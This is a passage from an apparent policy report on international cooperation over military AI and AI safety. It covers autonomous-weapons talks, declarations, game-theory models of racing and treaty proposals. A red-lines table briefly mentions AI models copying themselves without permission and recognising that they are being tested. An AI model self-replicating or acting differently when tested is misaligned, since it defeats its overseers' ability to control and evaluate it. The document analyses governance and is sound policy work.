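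By 2019 an expert group had agreed that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of a Stockholm peace research institute, describes growing support for banning weapons that nobody can use lawfully and restricting the rest. Countries still disagree about which weapons belong in which group.

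Much of the argument is about definitions. The United States, Russia, China and Israel want to keep the word "lethal", while most countries think it could exempt weapons that injure people or destroy property. India, Japan and Singapore want the definition to cover only weapons that identify targets as well as select and attack them, because a broader one might include ordinary guided missiles. Most countries accept the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", but the United States treats such control as good practice, while Austria thinks the law already requires it.

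The General Assembly does not need consensus, and its votes show how isolated the opponents of new rules are. It adopted non-binding resolutions on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4 in 2023, 166 to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025. The United States voted for the 2024 resolution but joined Russia, Israel, North Korea, Belarus and Burundi in voting against the 2025 one, while China abstained.

The talks reached a deadline in Geneva in November 2026, when the convention's 128 parties held a review conference. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that a clear majority backed a plan early in the week to negotiate a binding protocol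 by 2028, but by two o'clock on Saturday morning the draft referred only to negotiating "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both halves of that phrase, and by half past three delegates had replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed the mention of prohibitions.

Løvold, who clearly wants a treaty, calls the result a setback, while the Swiss chair calls it a significant step forward. The chair is right that there was a little progress, because the experts' previous task was to draft "elements" of an instrument and they must now draft the instrument itself in 2027 and 2028. But governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, and any one of them can block it.

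The majority could leave the forum, as supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did in 1997 and 2008. Those groups got binding treaties quickly, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.

### Declarations on military AI

Since 2023 governments have also discussed military AI more broadly, including software that analyses intelligence or recommends targets. In February 2023 the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which China did not join. According to a summary by Joint Base San Antonio, an American military base, countries that endorse the declaration say that military AI should have well-defined uses, that armies should test it throughout its life, and that senior officials should review the most consequential applications. Endorsements grew from 32 on the day the Bletchley summit opened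 to 54 by March 2024, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), whose texts are also not binding.

| Summit | Text | Endorsements | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | 57 | Yes | Yes |
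| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 on the day, later 45 | No | No |

The first count comes from Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*; other reports give figures from more than 50 to more than 60. The second comes from the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists the 45 names. Russia endorsed none of the three, and the hosts did not invite it to Seoul because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*.

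China probably objected to the forum in Seoul, or to something in the Blueprint other than its call for human control over the use of nuclear weapons. China had said in The Hague that it preferred to work through the UN, and two months after Seoul, Xi affirmed human control over nuclear decisions in his statement with Biden. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) focused on the nuclear provision in its headline, but the Blueprint was not a ban.

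Several attendees of the 2026 summit blamed the low numbers on tension between the United States and its European allies, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). A UN researcher who advised on the process added that some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. This discomfort cannot be the whole explanation, because the 2024 text gained endorsements even though officials had also called it more action-oriented than its predecessor.

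The 2026 text was not very demanding. An independent commission that grew out of the first summit had made five main recommendations, and governments adopted only two, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. They left out a binding agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, a permanent dialogue and a network of experts. RSIS also notes that every nuclear-armed state voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI and nuclear weapons. When the third summit closed, nobody had announced a fourth.

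### Why the safety summits left out armies

The governments at Bletchley and Seoul did not deal with military AI, and the UN also keeps it separate from civilian AI. One reason was that other forums for it already existed. Kamala Harris, then US vice-president, announced the first 32 endorsements of the American declaration on military AI on 1 November 2023, during the Bletchley summit, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. The hosts also wanted companies and China to attend, and a discussion of weapons would have brought in defence ministries that were reluctant to reveal their plans to either.

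UN voting suggests that separating civilian from military AI made agreement easier. The General Assembly adopted the American and Chinese resolutions on civilian AI by consensus in 2024, and set up the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue without a vote in August 2025. That December, the Netherlands and South Korea proposed a resolution on military AI that only arranged three days of informal discussion. The United States and Russia, which had let the civilian bodies be set up without a vote, were among five countries that voted against it.

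It is less certain that the Bletchley Declaration benefited from leaving out military AI. China had endorsed the military Call to Action nine months earlier, so it might well have accepted a vague sentence about military AI. The civilian statement in Paris in 2025 also left the subject out, and the United States still did not sign it.

The separation creates a problem because armies use much of the same technology as civilians. In July 2026 António Guterres warned that AI chips designed for civilian use were moving to the battlefield, Johnson reported. A future limit on frontier models that exempted military work would let a government move a forbidden training run from a company to its defence ministry. The summit texts impose no limits, so this loophole has not mattered much yet, but negotiators of a binding treaty would have to close it.

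### The result on each measure

In the table, the starting point for cyber security is the Morris worm of November 1988, which disabled thousands of computers and made network attacks front-page news. A reader interested only in attacks by states could start from the 2007 attacks on Estonia, which would shorten the wait for the norms from 27 years to eight. The starting point for both military columns is November 2012, when Human Rights Watch published a widely reported call to ban "killer robots". The scale is again 0 to 3.

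| Measure | UN cyber norms | Budapest Convention | Autonomous weapons talks | Military AI declarations | AI safety, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 27 years | 13 years | 18 months to first talks; no treaty after 14 years | 10 years | 7 months to Bletchley |
| Breadth | Every UN member | About 80 parties; Russia and China outside | 128 parties, including all the major powers | Both leading powers in 2023, neither in 2026 | Both leading powers at Bletchley; China outside the Network |
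| Obligation | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 for the summit texts and the Network |
| Precision | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Delegation | 0 | 1: members review one another's laws | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The 2015 promise on hacking would score 0 for obligation and delegation, 2 for precision and 1 for depth. The military declarations' score of 0 for depth is debatable, since some smaller countries may have written their first policies on military AI because of them. However, the United States based its declaration largely on rules its armed forces already had. The institutes' joint tests give AI safety slightly more depth than the military declarations, but less than the Budapest Convention, which led many countries to rewrite their criminal law. That convention required its parties to pursue criminals, but not to give up any hacking of their own.

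## Why did cooperation on AI safety go this far and no further?

Governments agreed quickly and widely on AI safety because they had to give up little. They could acknowledge a danger, pay for a scientific report and compare tests without losing any advantage over a rival. A government that kept to a limit on frontier AI would lose much more if its rival cheated, and neither the United States nor China has a reliable way to catch the other cheating.

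### Sharing tests

Suppose rival governments A and B each have secret tests for dangerous abilities in AI models. Each must decide whether to share its tests before it knows what the other will do. If both share, both get better tests, worth 4 points to each. A government that shares alone gives away its secrets for nothing and gets 0. A government that holds back gets 3 whatever the other does. The table lists A's points first.

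| | B shares | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A holds back | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If A thinks there is a chance p that B will share, sharing is worth 4p points to A on average and holding back is worth 3, so A does better by sharing only if p is more than 75 per cent. Sharing is worth 3.2 points on average if p is 80 per cent, but only 2.8 if p is 70 per cent. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Once both governments share, neither gains by stopping, so they need enough trust to begin but don't need inspectors or penalties to keep them sharing.

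### Slowing down

Now suppose that A and B can each slow the development of frontier AI or race ahead.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two sides, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. If B slows, A gets 5 points by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 1 point by racing and 0 by slowing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 point each, though they would get 3 each if both slowed. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust does not solve it. If p is the chance that B slows, A can expect 5p + (1 − p) points from racing and 3p from slowing. The difference is 1 + p, so the more A trusts B to slow, the more A gains by racing.

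The two governments need a way to detect racing and a penalty for it. Suppose inspectors catch a racer with probability d, and the penalty is F points. Racing while the other side slows is now worth 5 − dF on average, so slowing is the better choice if dF is more than 2. A penalty of 5 points is enough if inspectors catch more than 40 per cent of violations. If they catch only one in ten, the penalty has to be more than 20 points, ten times what a cheat gains, and few governments would agree to a penalty that large or carry it out.

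Most of what governments have agreed on since 2023, such as the joint tests and the scientific report, belongs to the first game.

### What the games leave out

Both games are played once, but governments deal with each other for years. Suppose each government says it will slow down until the other races, and race from then on. A government that cheats gets 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. With these numbers, slowing down is the better choice if each government values the next round at least half as much as the present one. So the two could keep to the slowdown without a court to enforce it, but only if each can see what the other is doing and expects a next round. A government that thinks the first country to build far more capable AI will stay ahead permanently has little reason to care about later rounds.

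A disaster that harms both countries changes the second game more. Suppose that whenever either government races, the risk of an accident lowers each one's payoff by 3 points on average. Racing alone is then worth 2 points, compared with 3 for slowing together. If B races, A still does better by racing too (−2 points instead of −3). Any shared loss above 2 points turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. With a loss of 3 points, slowing is the better choice if the other government is more than 50 per cent likely to slow.

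The kind of agreement leaders need therefore depends on how dangerous they think AI is. Finke similarly argues that states accepted costly and intrusive nuclear inspections because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. But both governments have to believe in the danger. If one thinks the shared harm is close to zero, it will race, and the other will then do better by racing too.

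The games also treat each country as a single player, although the companies that build the models compete with others in their own country.

### What rivals can safely share

Sharing is worth 4 points in the first game only if it does no harm. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four ways in which it could:

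- Safety research may make models more capable. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers can make it both safer and more useful.
- The rival may gain more from the work than the country that is ahead.
- The work may expose other secrets. To estimate how much damage AI hackers could do to a power grid, researchers need to know the grid's weak points.
- A partner may commit sabotage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

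They then assessed four areas of research against these risks.

| Area | Main danger | Ways to reduce it | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Reveals details of chips and security; a backdoor could let a rival fake compliance | Develop the methods in the open and pay people to find flaws | Less challenging |
| Shared protocols, such as a definition of an AI incident | Countries push standards that favour their own companies | Write down only what both sides already know | Less challenging |
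| Shared infrastructure, such as computers for research | A partner misuses it or tampers with it | Share testing software rather than national systems | More challenging |
| Methods for testing models | Ways to bring out a model's full ability also help a rival improve its own | Test for less sensitive problems, such as bias | More challenging |

The danger in the last row is real. Testers found that models did much better on many tasks when told to think step by step, and some developers have since built that instruction into their products.

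Bucknall and colleagues based these judgements on argument and did not measure the risks or compare the benefits. An area could be safe to share because it achieves little. Joint research on verification is safer than verification itself, since inspectors in a working data centre would see how its owner protects it.

The ranking nevertheless fits what has happened. The Network works mainly on testing, one of the harder areas, but most of its members are allies. The American and Chinese governments, which trust each other less, have agreed to report incidents, which needs little more than a shared protocol. The exchange on testing that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants would be fairly safe if it covered only procedures.

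Sometimes a leading country gains by sharing technology even if it gets nothing in return. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both countries, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets. A method that reliably stopped AI models from copying themselves might be worth giving away for the same reason.

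### Why agreement came quickly

The public alarm of 2023 is the most obvious explanation for the speed of cooperation. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) credits the launch of ChatGPT with setting off an unprecedented wave of policy. The timing supports this, since governments had done little about frontier models before then. Alarm had a similar effect in 2026. Shortly before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that September, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the leaders' agenda.

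But alarm has not so far produced binding limits. In March 2026, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* argued that rapid progress might become politically feasible only in a crisis. The incidents that summer were a mild test of this idea. They brought leaders back to the subject within months, but the resulting texts were voluntary, like those of 2023. This could mean that the shock was too small or that alarm is not enough to produce binding limits.

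Middle powers provided forums for responding to the alarm about AI. Britain called the first summit, South Korea co-hosted the second, and Norway and Finland led the Call for Control in September 2026. Barbados held a Special Summit on AI Safety that November, where participants backed an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). They also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give poorer countries some computing power of their own. Hosts gain influence from such meetings while giving up little. The role of middle powers helps explain why the agreements came quickly and included many countries. It also helps explain why they were weak, since no middle power can commit the United States or China to anything.

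Cooperation was also easier because there were few companies to invite. Belfield estimates that governments could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because hardly anyone else can afford to train a frontier model. Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments on a single day, which would have been much harder to arrange in an industry with thousands of firms.

The AI industry is small enough to bring together easily, but its members may not agree. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reported that by November 2026, executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX had urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta wanted to press ahead. Big companies can also take their case directly to a president. In September 2026, after a meeting at the White House, AI executives signed an accord to police themselves. Euronews' *AI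 executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) reported the accord as "morally binding".

### Why it stopped short of limits

Donald Trump's return to office interrupted cooperation. The Geneva talks with China ended, and the United States refused to sign the Paris statement of 2025. His administration complained in its AI Action Plan that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations", as quoted in Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*.

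But the change of government doesn't explain why the earlier texts were weak. Joe Biden and Rishi Sunak were both sympathetic to AI safety, but neither proposed a treaty to limit frontier models. Biden ordered American developers to report their largest training runs, but did not cap those runs. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but in 2026 he agreed to a standing dialogue on AI with China, which Biden had not achieved.

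The commercial and strategic value of being ahead in AI is a better explanation, because it was present throughout. Companies spend billions of dollars on frontier models and need to earn the money back. The American government sees the country's lead as a matter of security and uses export controls on chips to protect it. Governments avoided binding limits under both presidents and after both waves of alarm.

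This evidence is still thin because there are only two American administrations to compare. It is also hard to tell how much cooperation was limited by the value governments place on being ahead, and how much by the lack of verification. Nobody has yet offered governments a limit on frontier AI that they could confidently check, so it is unclear whether they would refuse one.

### A treaty with conditions

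Most proposals for a binding agreement start by setting a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), above which rules apply. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the lowest threshold ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. A threshold of 10²¹ FLOP would have covered GPT-2, a model from 2019, while 10²⁵ FLOP is the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk.

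Their own proposal is a conditional treaty. AI safety institutes would set the threshold and periodically examine every model above it during development, with access to the model's inner workings. If they found the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to pause the work. Private auditors would check each developer's security and management, and companies that rent out computing power would have to identify their customers and report their usage. The treaty would ideally cover military models too, and would need both the United States and China.

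The proposed treaty is one of the more practical proposals because it builds on existing institutions. Its weak point is how the decision to pause would be made. The treaty would require institutes to be convinced that a model's risk was acceptable, but the British institute has said that its tests cannot certify a model as safe. An institute may also be able to examine secret details only if the model was developed in its own country. China would then have to accept an American institute's verdict on an American model, and the United States would have to accept a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese one, although the two countries have never published a joint test.

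Scholefield and colleagues also rank four ways to check compliance, from most to least feasible: customs and financial records, remote sensing, inspections, and devices built into chips. The easier methods prove less. Customs records can show that a company bought 50,000 chips, and a satellite can show the building that houses them, but neither can show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Inspectors with enough access might find out, and a device in the chip might do so without revealing much else, but researchers still have to show that such devices would work.

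### A halt to superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. Written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, it proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of advanced Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect far more than the biggest companies.

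They also want to ban some research, because better training methods can produce more capable models with the same computing power. This ban would be the hardest part to verify, because inspectors can count chips but a researcher can work out a new method on paper. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check such a ban but leaves open which research it should cover. Verification would depend heavily on interviews and whistleblowers. The governments that signed the Paris Declaration in November 2026 have promised confidential channels for whistleblowers, which could help, although the declaration bans no research.

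Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would hurt industry and financial markets, give up America's lead and risk leaking secrets through inspections. They also say the political will for it doesn't exist. They think it is worth these drawbacks because they expect racing to do extreme harm to all sides, which turns the second game into a stag hunt. Someone who expects a much smaller disaster could accept all their technical claims and still reject the agreement.

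A treaty also needs penalties. Finke describes a system in which the parties would jointly hold the digital keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could stop the others' work by withholding a key. Without something like that, the great powers would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Rewards, such as Belfield's rule tying chip imports to inspections, could partly replace penalties. But that rule would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most advanced AI chips.

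### The Red Lines deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things that AI must never do or be used for. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and senior Chinese scientists. Staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed too, but Transformer noted when the campaign began that the companies' chief executives had not. The organisations that signed include Z.ai, the Chinese developer that had still not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

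The campaign offers examples of red lines but does not endorse any particular list. Checking them would take very different methods:

| Possible red line | What a checker would need | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AI that pretends to be human | Ordinary use of the product | Very large number of products |
| No AI that copies itself without permission | Tests of unreleased models | Models may recognise a test |
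| No AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction | Tests based on dangerous knowledge | Governments keep the best tests secret |
| No AI control of nuclear launches | Access to military command systems | No nuclear power would allow it |

The campaign argues that red lines are feasible because they are the lowest common denominator among governments. But the easiest lines to agree on are those that nobody planned to cross, so an agreement on them may have as little depth as the Lima statement on nuclear weapons. The campaign's list of precedents is also too generous, since it counts the divisive, non-binding UN declaration on human cloning as a success.

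The campaign asked for red lines to be in operation, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. That deadline was never realistic, because under the campaign's own suggested timetable, governments would only be starting or inviting negotiations by then, through a UN resolution or a joint statement by ministers. The Call for Control came closest, by asking UN members to explore a new institution.

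With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments had not agreed on a list of red lines or a way to enforce them. In Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres gave them a new deadline, asking for a multilateral framework on AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier AI and common methods to evaluate and verify its risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).
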